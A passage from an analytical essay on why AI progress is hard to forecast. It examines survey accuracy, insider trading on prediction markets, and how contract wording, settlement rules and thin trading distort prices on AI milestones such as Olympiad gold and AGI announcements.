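The most obvious objection is that respondents chose to take the survey. If many of them expected fast progress, they would look like good forecasters in any year when progress was fast. But Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, a difference that chance could easily explain. This suggests that a belief in fast progress didn't produce the good results on its own. The survey can't show how people with no interest in AI would have done, because few of them answered.

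A stronger objection is that the evidence comes from a single year, and the five benchmark results aren't independent of one another. In two earlier exercises, a set of forecasts collected by the company Hypermind in 2021 and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, forecasters mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. The 2025 result might mean that forecasters have learned to extend trends, or that this group was unusually optimistic and progress that year happened to match its optimism.

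The survey was also not a market, and there was little trading or forecasting elsewhere to compare it with. Metaculus carried the same questions, but in February 2025 only three or four people had answered each one. Their forecasts were 77.3% for SWE-bench Verified, 62.3% for Cybench and $19.7 billion for revenue. The last two were far too low, like the survey's. Manifold had a play-money market on the RE-Bench question, *What will be the best normalized score achieved*. In May 2025 its traders gave the correct range, 1.0 to 1.2, only a 19% chance, though the middle of their distribution was close to the survey's 1.1. They may have been copying the survey. These comparisons don't show whether a busy real-money market would have done better.

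### Revenue and other effects outside the laboratory

The respondents' forecasts were much worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Their median revenue forecast was about half the true figure, and only 58% of their 80% confidence ranges contained the answer. They overestimated public concern. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

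Epoch AI attributes part of the revenue error to another outdated figure. The survey's $4.7 billion was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. It grew by a factor of 4.8, so even a forecast of three times the corrected figure, or $19.2 billion, would have been too low.

The survey's background notes showed a steeper trend, however. They put OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at $1.3 billion in October 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024. Anthropic's was $100 million in September 2023 and was projected to reach $1 billion by the end of 2024. If each company had kept growing at its own rate, their combined annualised revenue would have reached about $25 billion by the end of 2025. That is still below the actual figure, but it would have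 cut the forecast error by more than half. The calculation is easier in hindsight, and Anthropic's trend rests on only two figures. Still, revenue gives more support than any of the benchmarks to the view that forecasters neglect public trends.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. In a review of her forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she says she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too low on revenue, which she forecast at about $17 billion. She had multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate that seemed reasonable.

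The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three resolved Yes, for an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. The weapons resolution is doubtful. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system. Without it, the average is 0.14, but that covers only two questions.

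Epoch AI suggests that people forecast real-world effects less well because there is less reliable data to extrapolate from. Tests also differ from the work they imitate. RE-Bench's problems are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. A correct forecast of a test score therefore does not establish how much of the work models will take over.

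Experts disagree more about how AI will affect the economy than about its benchmark scores. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts to forecast those effects and examined why their answers differed. The main reason was that the experts held different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, while their views on how soon it would arrive mattered less. The participants included 69 leading economists and 52 AI industry and policy experts, according to a Forecasting Research Institute summary of the study. A longer record of benchmark scores would do little to settle this disagreement.

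### Which trend to extend in 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and closed it on 25 January. They do not appear to have published interim results. Other forecasts of the same measures show how much a forecast depends on which trend the forecaster chooses.

In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. The record would reach about 17 hours by the end of 2026 if horizons doubled every seven months, roughly the average pace since 2019, and about 46 hours if they doubled every four months, closer to the recent pace. Cotra forecast 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for the next model. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026),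 Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. She also warned that METR's test had too few long tasks to measure such a model well. The plausible range for the 12-hour estimate was 5 to 66 hours.

Traders and experts chose different trends too. In March 2026, the odds on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median of just under four months. A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a panel about a stricter measure, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected this length to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Those figures imply a doubling about every seven months.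 The traders' forecast was nearly twice as fast, although both groups could see the same published scores.

Forecasts of the Epoch Capabilities Index differed in a similar way. In January the record was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra forecast 169, almost exactly what that rate would produce. The April odds on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* had a median of about 174, which implies that traders expected progress to speed up.

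In August, Cotra checked ten more of her forecasts about specific tasks with help from two AI models. She concluded in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, and several systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Progress in practical organising was about on schedule. She found no clear case of an AI planning a child's birthday party from start to finish, and thought AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests.

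## The view that markets need traders with inside knowledge

Another explanation of the AI record is that the missing evidence is available only inside the laboratories. Employees learn launch dates and finished models' scores before the public does. On this view, a market can forecast AI well only if some of these insiders trade, because their trades make the price reflect what they know. In the AI Digest survey, for example, an employee who had already seen o3's FrontierMath score could have corrected much of the error in the early forecasts. Trading on an exchange would have given her a financial reason to do so, whereas a survey gives her none.

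### How an informed trade moves a price

An insider who knows that an event will happen profits by buying at any price below $1. The people who trade with her usually can't tell that she is an insider, so they protect themselves by asking everyone for better terms. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this in 1985.

Suppose public evidence gives an event a 30% chance, and Tom offers to buy or sell one contract at a time. One order in ten comes from an insider who knows the outcome. The rest come from people who are as likely to buy as to sell. If the event is going to happen, 55% of the orders Tom receives are orders to buy: all of the insiders' orders and half of everyone else's. If it isn't, 45% are. When someone asks to buy, the chance of the event is therefore

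0.3 × 0.55 / (0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.45) = 0.344.

Tom has to charge 34.4 cents to break even. By the same reasoning, he can pay a seller only 26 cents. In general, if insiders place a share m of the orders, each purchase multiplies the odds of the event by (1 + m)/(1 − m), and each sale divides them by the same number. The table shows how this affects Ruth, who has no inside knowledge, and the accuracy of the price.

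| Share of orders from insiders | Tom sells at | Tom buys at | Ruth's average loss when she buys | Orders needed to take the price from 30% to 90%, if the event will happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.4 cents | 29.6 cents | 0.4 cents | about 15,000 |
| 10% | 34.4 cents | 26.0 cents | 4.4 cents | about 150 |
| 50% | 56.3 cents | 12.5 cents | 26.3 cents | about 6 |

The price approaches the truth fastest when insiders are common, but that is also when Ruth loses most. If people like her give up, insiders place a larger share of the remaining orders. Tom then has to widen the gap between his prices, and more people leave. If only insiders remain, he will lose money unless he refuses to trade. The insiders then have nobody to profit from, so the price stops improving.

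How far this goes on a real exchange depends on why the other people trade. Someone who bets on football for fun may accept a small average loss. Total trading reached a record in October 2026 after months of news about insiders, so the news hasn't driven people away from prediction markets in general. But most of that trading was on sport, so it is weak evidence of whether outsiders still want to trade on OpenAI's launch dates.

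The model also leaves out copying. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so anyone can see a large bet from a new wallet (an account there) and copy it. Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business* describes a tool called Insider Finder that flags such trades. Copying can make a small informed trade move the price a lot. A gambler with a new wallet and no information can also move the price if enough people mistake him for an insider and copy him.

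### The OpenAI dismissal and the suspicious wallets

In February 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for trading on its confidential information. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, an internal investigation found that the person had used this information "in connection with external prediction markets". The Information, a technology news site, also reported the dismissal. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades.

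WIRED's report also drew on an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, which found 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets. The bets concerned events such as the launches of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). One new wallet made over $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return as OpenAI's chief executive after the board removed him in November 2023. Before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025, 13 wallets with no earlier activity bet $309,486 on the launch date. Gizmodo reported that all 13 had opened within 40 hours of the announcement.

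The dismissal shows that OpenAI concluded one employee had misused its information. The claim that insiders controlled the 60 wallets is an inference from the timing and size of the bets. Neither Tech Times nor Gizmodo reports any link between the wallets and the dismissed employee, or says how many new wallets bet heavily on OpenAI launches and lost. The 13 browser wallets might belong to several employees, to one person, or to one insider and a dozen people who copied the insider's bets.

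Even if insiders placed these bets, they may not have improved the forecast much. The trade that Insider Finder flagged was a $40,000 bet in October 2025 that OpenAI would launch a browser by the end of the month, and it made a $7,000 profit. The bettor paid about 85 cents for each dollar returned, so the market price already implied roughly an 85% chance of a launch. Public hints or earlier trades by insiders could explain that price. A contract on a launch by 31 October drew $8 million of trading from 3,607 traders, according to the data site Struct's *OpenAI browser by October 31?*. If the 13 wallets all traded there, which is not certain, their stakes made up about 4% of the total.

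The Information found a similar pattern two months later. In the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that the company would release a new model by the 13th. Four of them made over $13,000 combined. The bets are suspicious, but traders without inside knowledge could have made the same money by guessing correctly.

In May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with insider trading. They say he looked up confidential data in an internal tool and then bet on which people Google would name as the most searched of 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, he risked about $2.75 million in seven weeks and made about $1.2 million. One alleged bet was that the singer d4vd would come top, when Polymarket put the chance near zero (Fortune, 2026). His lawyers have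 said they are considering several defences. The contracts had nothing to do with AI progress, but if the allegations are true, outsiders had almost no idea of an answer that Google already had on file. People who hold the inside-knowledge view think the same is true of AI.

### What employees know and what nobody knows yet

Some employees of an AI company know its planned launch dates, its product names and the scores of models it has finished testing, but they don't know the results of unfinished research. Those results belong to ε, the part of an asset's return that no trader can observe in advance in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. For example, OpenAI's result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad surprised the company's own staff.

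Employees have some advantage in forecasting unfinished work because they know which methods their company is trying, how much computing power it has set aside and how the early tests look. But many AI questions are about the best score by any company, and an engineer at one laboratory may know little more than the public about the others. Her own company can also change its plans, so even a launch date is not certain until the product is out.

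The suspicious AI bets also came very late. Suppose a 90-day contract on a launch trades at 60% until insiders push it to 95% for the last 40 hours, and the launch happens. On the final day, their trades improve the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.0025. Averaged over the 90 days, they improve it only from 0.160 to 0.157. Many of the AI forecasts that people call failures date from a year or more before the result, when there was usually no finished score for anyone to leak. Inside trading could therefore make prices much more accurate just before the result and do almost nothing to improve those earlier forecasts.

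### Bets on military operations

The best-documented allegations of insider trading concern war, the subject on which markets supposedly do well because the evidence is public. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier, helped plan the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Infobae's *La defensa del exmilitar acusado de apostar con información sobre la detención* (2026) reports that prosecutors say he was involved from about 8 December 2025 and placed 13 bets on Polymarket between 27 December and the night before the raid. He allegedly bet about $33,000 on contracts including one on Maduro leaving power, and made $409,881. He has pleaded not guilty.

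On those figures, Van Dyke paid about 7 cents for each dollar he got back. Market prices therefore implied a very low chance of the outcomes he won on in the last week before the raid, even while someone who knew the plan was buying. He had no incentive to correct the price, because raising it made his next contract more expensive, and $33,000 was too little to correct it fully. A large profit for an insider is a sign that the price stayed wrong while he was buying.

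Traders bet even closer to the event before US strikes on Iran. Digi24's *Un militar este judecat la New York pentru pariuri ilegale*, citing the news agency AFP, reports that several accounts made about $1.2 million by betting on the date operations would begin, only hours before the first strikes.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit group, has looked for such bets across Polymarket. It counted a bet as a long shot if someone staked at least $2,500 within an hour on an outcome priced at 35% or less. It identified 556 wallets, which it calls "Orcas", that opened, won a long-shot bet, and often then cashed out and disappeared. Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) reports that 152 of them did especially well in military and defence markets, winning 97.2% of the time and making $8 million.

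Much of that win rate comes from the group's method. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* defines an Orca partly by a win rate above 75% on long shots. Suppose 1,000 people with no information each open a wallet, place one bet at 35% and then stop. If the prices are right, about 350 of them win, and all 350 have a perfect record. The same problem affects the group's finding that Orcas earned an average return of 132%, while larger and automated traders lost 1 or 2%.

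The order of the bets is better evidence, because the definition doesn't guarantee it. Orcas consistently bet first around major military events. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* describes large traders and bots following their bets before the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026. If the Orcas were insiders, prices on those strikes reflected leaks that other traders had amplified. Otherwise, the followers were copying lucky bets.

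How far ahead a forecast was accurate helps show whether its accuracy came from leaks or public evidence. Bets placed hours before a strike can't have improved the previous week's price, and Van Dyke's bets can't have improved a price from mid-December. An accurate forecast a month ahead is more likely to come from public evidence, though a leak that early is possible, since Van Dyke allegedly knew of the plan for almost three weeks before his first bet. Scoring war contracts on their final prices may therefore credit public evidence with accuracy that came from insiders' bets. This is less of a concern for forecasts of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine on platforms such as Metaculus, where insiders had no contracts to trade.

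### Whether insiders should be allowed to trade

Robin Hanson, an economist and early advocate of prediction markets, defends insider trading because people consult these markets to get accurate prices. A trader who knows the answer makes the price more useful to everyone who reads it, including the many people who never trade. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, made a similar argument in 2025, praising the market for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information". The public could benefit considerably from such trading on AI. If a company kept quiet about finding that an unreleased model was dangerous, a market price might be the first warning outsiders got.

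This argument's weak point is that the company could announce what it knows. The price doesn't reflect a launch date or a test score because the company keeps it secret, and it can do so only if an employee breaks a promise. Her profit comes from the losses of other traders, who will demand better terms or leave. She also has a reason to stay silent until she has finished buying, and her trades may reveal the information only a few hours before the company would have announced it.

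Insiders can sometimes change the outcome as well as foresee it. The Block's *Kalshi's Quintenz says insider trading is 'just easier to see'* (2026) reports an example from Dan Berkovitz, a former commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees these exchanges. Some contracts pay out if a public figure says a particular word, so the speaker can decide the result. An engineer who could delay a model's release by a week could do the same. In war, the price itself can do harm, because if traders can spot a soldier's bets, the country he is about to attack can spot them too.

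Much of this disagreement depends on how many outsiders would leave if exchanges let insiders trade openly, and on how early the insiders would trade. The OpenAI and military cases provide some discouraging evidence about timing, since the suspicious bets came only hours or days before the event. They provide almost no evidence about how many outsiders would leave, because nobody has compared similar contracts with and without insiders.

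### US rules and platform policies at the end of 2026

The two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, now say they oppose insider trading. In February 2026 Kalshi announced that it had barred two people for it, a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast and a former candidate for governor of California. Polymarket says it flagged Spagnuolo and worked with the authorities (CBS News, *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*). It also reported Van Dyke. OpenAI and Google forbid employees to bet with confidential information, and The Information reported in December 2025 that more companies were extending their rules on share trading to prediction markets.

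US prosecutors have relied mainly on general laws against fraud. According to Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets*, they charged both men under section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's Regulation 180.1. They argue that someone who gets confidential information through a position of trust may not trade on it for personal gain. That theory wouldn't cover a trader who worked out a launch date from public job adverts. In Van Dyke's case, the government also used section 4c(a) of the act, which restricts trading by federal employees on non-public government information.

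The CFTC asked for public comment on event contracts in March 2026 and has since issued some guidance. At a forum in November, three former commissioners wanted more guidance. Berkovitz said exchanges need limits on who may trade, and that these should cover employees of any organisation a contract concerns. Brian Quintenz, who now sits on Kalshi's board, argued that the stock market has far more insider trading and that the risk of it shouldn't make a market illegal. He agreed that the agency should explain how it judges whether a contract is easy to manipulate.

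Courts have not settled how far existing law reaches. Van Dyke's trial was due to begin in New York on 7 December 2026. His lawyers call the charges unprecedented, and prosecutors expect him to argue that such trading was "common" among military personnel, according to The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says*. The wire-fraud charge may be vulnerable because that law protects property, and lawyers writing for Mondaq doubt that classified information qualifies, since it has no commercial value. Google's search data does have commercial value, so that objection wouldn't apply to it. A more basic question in both cases is whether the bets were swaps, a kind of financial contract that the Commodity Exchange Act covers. The judge has said the trial must determine this for Van Dyke's bets. If they were not swaps, prosecutors would have a much harder time using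 that act against an AI company's employee who bets on a launch.

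## The view that badly built contracts explain the AI record

Some people think AI is no harder to forecast than other subjects, and blame the markets' poor record on the contracts and how people trade them. On this view, traders could forecast AI milestones reasonably well if exchanges gave them clear questions and enough money to compete for. In practice, contracts often pay out on something other than the event in their title, those that settle far in the future tie up traders' money, and so few people trade that a small order can move the price a lot. The price is then a poor guide to AI progress, however well the traders understand AI.

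### The Olympiad contract of 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. On Polymarket, 929 traders exchanged about $1 million on the contract "AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?", according to Struct. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, as Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes. Even so, the last recorded trades priced Yes at 0.1 cents and No at 99.9 cents, so the contract almost certainly settled as No.

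The reason lies in the rules, which required an AI to get a gold medal in the Olympiad and named two bodies as the source for deciding whether one had: the IMO Grand Challenge, an academic challenge for AI systems, and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, a prize backed by the trading firm XTX Markets. The contract would pay if either body showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize. The rules did not mention announcements by AI companies. Kalshi's version relied on nearly the same judges, the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, according to Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*.

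The laboratories' results didn't fit these rules. OpenAI claimed only "gold medal-level performance", in the announcement that Willison reproduces in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. El País' *Cómo los gigantes de la IA intentaron tomar al asalto* (2026) argues that the companies never won the medals that headlines gave them. OpenAI didn't enter the contest and the Olympiad's markers never graded its model, according to a passage of the same article on Menéame, a Spanish link-sharing site. According to a commenter on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the Grand Challenge also required open-source systems and, as the commenter understood it, proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's model was private and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

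Settling the contract as No was therefore defensible, but nobody could tell from the price what traders thought about AI. If Yes had stood at 20 cents before the Olympiad, traders might have doubted that AI could solve the problems, or been confident that it could but doubted that either body would recognise the result.

Other versions of the question had different terms. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* counted a gold-level score under human time limits if reliable publications reported it within a month. A stricter Manifold contract, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), required a model that some members of the public could already use, and it resolved No nine days after the Olympiad ended. A private wager, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, used Metaculus's conditions except the requirement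 that the system be open source. The same result could settle one of these questions as Yes and another as No, so pooling them as forecasts of "AI winning gold" mixes several events.

But clear wording didn't make the result easy to foresee. The Manifold contract that accepted press reports stood at 44% on 1 July 2025, less than three weeks before the announcements. Its traders had little reason to worry about how it would settle, so most of their doubt must have been about AI.

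### Why the 2026 price fell after perfect scores

In November 2025, Polymarket opened a contract on the 2026 Olympiad with the same rules as its earlier one. Records from Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* and the monitoring site Orrery show that the new contract attracted about a hundredth as much trading and that its price behaved oddly.

| Date in 2026 | Price of Yes | Money involved |
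|---|---|---|
| Late April | 78 cents | $2,600 in standing offers |
| May | 60 to 72 cents | $4,776 traded since opening |
| June | 82 cents | About $6,000 traded, $1,596 in standing offers |
| 23 August | 15 to 22 cents | $10,014 traded |

In July, between the last two rows, Huawei and the Chinese social-media company RedNote announced perfect scores on the new problems. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, according to Infostart's *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (2026). RedNote says the Olympiad's organisers graded its model's solutions and that nobody helped the model. The price of "AI wins gold" had fallen by about three-quarters, although AI had scored higher than a gold medal requires.

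The price makes sense as a product of two probabilities. If the contract can't pay unless an AI reaches the gold standard, then

price = g × s,

where g is the chance that an AI reaches it and s is the chance that the contract then settles as Yes. After the perfect scores g was practically 1, so the August price was an estimate of s alone, about 15 to 22%. In June the price was 82%. Since g can't exceed 1, traders must then have put s at 82% or more. If they had held their August view of the rules in June, the price could not have been above about 22%, even with AI certain to succeed.

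The commentary on Polymarket's page changed along with the price. In May, Polymarket attributed the high price mainly to the laboratories' rapid progress and briefly warned about the entry rules. In August, it attributed the low price to the difference between solving the problems afterwards and competing, and pointed out that only school students under 20 may enter. That restriction already applied in May, and the 2025 contract had ended near zero under the same wording, even after two gold-level scores.

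Traders who bought in June may have had some reason to hope that the organisers would create an official category for AI, or that one of the two bodies would declare a winner. Neither happened in July, which gave traders new information. Still, 82% looks far too confident given what had happened to the previous contract. If the 2026 contract also settles as No, the June price will have a very poor Brier score of 0.67, even though the buyers were right about what AI could do.

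### Who decides what happened

*What to do when prediction markets fail*, published by a16z crypto, argues that once people distrust the settlement process, prices reflect both the event's probability and guesses about the ruling. One example is a contract on when a US government shutdown would end. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November 2025, but the rules relied on a government website that nobody updated until the 13th, so traders who had picked the 12th lost. In another contract, traders bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit. The first ruling was Yes, but holders of UMA, Polymarket's voting cryptocurrency, overturned it.

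An exchange can also issue a "clarification" after people have bought. Mint's *How a student's surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero*, a story from the Wall Street Journal, describes a student who bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy disclosed on 1 June that it had sold some the week before, and because trading was still open, he bought thousands of contracts that looked certain to pay. Polymarket then announced that the disclosure had come too late to count, and he lost $35,000. A spokeswoman said clarifications keep settlements consistent with a contract's stated terms and intended meaning. Critics say they change the rules of a bet.

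Traders disagree about how serious the problem is. Some who commented on Astral Codex Ten say Kalshi writes better rules than Polymarket, and that buying enough UMA to control a vote costs much less than the sums at stake in the contracts. The blog's author had written that his impression was that exchanges handled the disputed settlements as well as possible. We can't tell from a few notorious cases how often disputes distort prices, and none of these involved AI. But if contracts about things as concrete as a suit or a sale of bitcoin can cause disputes, contracts about "artificial general intelligence" surely can too.

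### What "AGI" and "best" mean in a contract

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means AI that can do most of what people can do. Polymarket's contract on AGI doesn't define the term, but pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces that the company has created it, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* lists $358,000 of trading for the 2025 version and a final Yes price of 0.1 cents.

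What a company announces depends partly on what it stands to gain. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were once set to end if OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* explains that the companies removed this condition on 27 April 2026. The change altered OpenAI's reasons for announcing AGI or avoiding the announcement, but not its models. A sensible trader betting on such an announcement might have changed her price that day, and a reader who took the price as a forecast of AI progress would have misunderstood the move.

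Tech Trenches finds at least three meanings of "AGI" at OpenAI. The company's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly used a threshold of $100 billion in profit. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" and said that he personally thought "we're there".

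Brockman is clearly an official representative, but it is debatable whether his personal opinion counts as a company announcement. Benzinga was still discussing the odds four days later in *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026), so Brockman's remark apparently hadn't settled the contract. ClearMarket, which grades contract rules, had given this contract a C months earlier in *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, because its rules allow several sources and don't say which prevails if they conflict. Yes then stood at 12%, which was a forecast of what OpenAI would say publicly and how voters would interpret it.

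Exchanges can avoid the ambiguity by using a published number. Kalshi's contract on which company will have the best AI at the end of 2026 uses the LM Arena ranking, which is based on users' votes between pairs of answers. By 14 August traders had exchanged $8.7 million on it and gave Anthropic's Claude about a 66% chance, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). Anyone can check the ranking, and the volume is hundreds of times that of the 2026 Olympiad contract. But the ranking measures which model voters like best, and Asterisk objects that AI experts don't regard such votes as a credible measure of ability. A clearer contract can be less useful to someone who wants to know which model does a job best.

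### Money locked up for years

Traders who know a price is wrong may still not profit from correcting it. Suppose Tom can earn 4% a year on savings. A dollar he is certain to receive in five years is worth 1/1.04⁵, or about 82 cents, today. If a five-year contract is on something impossible, No is certain to pay $1, but Tom gains nothing by buying it for 82 cents, since his savings would grow just as much. Yes and No prices add up to about $1, so Yes can stay at 18 cents even though everybody knows the event won't happen.

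The same reasoning works for any probability. Let d be today's value of a dollar paid at settlement and p the true chance of the event. Buying Yes is worthwhile only at a price below pd, and buying No is worthwhile only if Yes costs more than 1 − (1 − p)d. Nobody gains by trading between those two prices, which are always 1 − d apart. For unlikely events, most of that range is above the true probability. The table gives the range for an event with a 10% chance, ignoring fees and risk.

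| Time to settlement | Yes prices nobody gains by correcting, if money earns 4% elsewhere | The same, if money earns 20% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9.8 to 11.7 cents | 9.1 to 17.8 cents |
| 1 year | 9.6 to 13.5 cents | 8.3 to 25.0 cents |
| 5 years | 8.2 to 26.0 cents | 4.0 to 63.8 cents |
| 10 years | 6.8 to 39.2 cents | 1.6 to 85.5 cents |

The last column matters because a good trader who passes up a long contract may put the money into a series of short ones rather than a savings account. Traders face the same choice with play money. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a trader reported betting a market on the Olympiad down from 58% to 40% but expected the stake to be tied up for years. Someone replied, conceding that long markets often aren't worth the wait when a trader could use the same money on quicker ones.

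Exchanges can shrink the distortion by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi pays 3.25% on all positions and on idle cash, according to Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem*. If savings pay 4%, Kalshi's traders give up about 0.75% a year, and the five-year gap shrinks from 18 cents to under 4. Polymarket pays 4% on certain contracts and says this is meant to keep long-term prices accurate, though it can change the rate at any time. The contracts it chose at launch covered politics and geopolitics, including the 2028 US presidential election and the leadership of Russia and China, according to blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions*.

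Locked-up money explains little about the Olympiad contract. In June 2026 the contract had about half a year left to run, so at 4% interest, tying up money until it settled could explain a gap of only 2 cents between price and probability. No was selling for 18 cents, so a buyer who thought it had an 80% chance could expect to more than quadruple her money by December.

### How little money stands behind a price

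But a buyer at those prices couldn't have earned much in total. One trader bought No at 18 cents seven times in about a week that June, spending about $13 altogether. If the contract settles as No, the trader will make a profit of about $58. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders do research only if they expect the profit to cover its cost, and few people will study the rules of two mathematics prizes to earn $58.

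Thin trading also makes the price jump. Judging from the trades in Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, someone in May spent about $20 on Yes, used up the offers at 71 cents and paid 83 cents for the last contract or two. About a day later, someone else spent $3.05 buying at 61 cents. A newspaper quoting the latest price could have reported an 83% chance or a 61% chance, depending on the day.

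The 2026 Olympiad contract was an extreme case but not the only one. In August 2026 Polymarket had a contract on whether GPT-6 Astra would enter the Arena ranking with a score of at least 1490. Orrery's *Will OpenAI’s Astra model debut on the Arena Leaderboard* (2026) shows $1,200 in standing offers and an 8-cent gap between buyers' and sellers' prices. The price had risen 14.5 cents in an hour. With a gap that wide around a midpoint of 70 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 73% has no reason to trade, so the price doesn't reflect her estimate.

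### Whether more trading would help

The Asterisk essay tests this view on a large scale. Its writer began with about 194,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts and removed those on subjects he thought were never useful, such as sport, cryptocurrency prices and celebrities. He used his company's AI tools to pick out 6,797 contracts whose prices might help somebody, such as those on the risk of war or what happens to a tariff. Of these, 5,703 had settled.

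Contracts with more trading were more accurate among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. He found no statistically significant relationship between trading volume and accuracy among shorter contracts. He suggests that popular contracts may attract poorly informed traders, or that high volume may come from a few people betting thousands each.

The result for long contracts somewhat supports the view that thin trading harms AI forecasts, since many forecasts people care about look a year or more ahead. But traders may be drawn to subjects with plenty of public evidence, where forecasting is easier anyway. The writer tried to limit this problem by comparing similar contracts on the same exchange, though these can still differ in how much people know about them.

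His example from the pandemic has the same problem. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly contracts on COVID-19 that drew only about $8,000 each. A contract on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and settled as Yes. Thin trading may have made that price less accurate, but a new variant would have surprised traders in a busy market too.

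The industry's growth hasn't obviously helped the useful contracts. Their median volume fell from $81,000 around the 2024 US election to $42,000 in early 2026, and their accuracy stopped improving in early 2025. The writer judges the AI contracts too poor to help anyone choose a model or write a regulation. He singles out Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI, which cover too short a period to affect any decision. He also sells AI forecasts and expects people to look for them from chatbots instead of markets, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

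In January 2026, Astral Codex Ten defended the exchanges. It argued that the thousands of people who had put $6 million into a contract on Iran's leader had probably found the most accurate probability that existing knowledge allowed, and that the puzzle was why society used such numbers so little. That defence applies to heavily traded contracts with a fairly clear outcome, and few AI contracts are like that. Polymarket's chief executive goes further and calls his exchange "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now". Asterisk replies that the exchanges haven't demonstrated any advantage over other forecasting methods, and that too few questions overlap to compare them properly with Manifold or Metaculus.

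That missing comparison matters a good deal for AI, where most of the record comes from forecasting platforms and surveys. Locked-up money and thin order books can't have distorted a Metaculus median or the AI Digest survey, though ambiguous questions or having only three or four forecasters can distort such results. Where many people answered a clear question and missed badly, contract design doesn't explain the error.

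## What forecasts of the 2022 Russian invasion of Ukraine show

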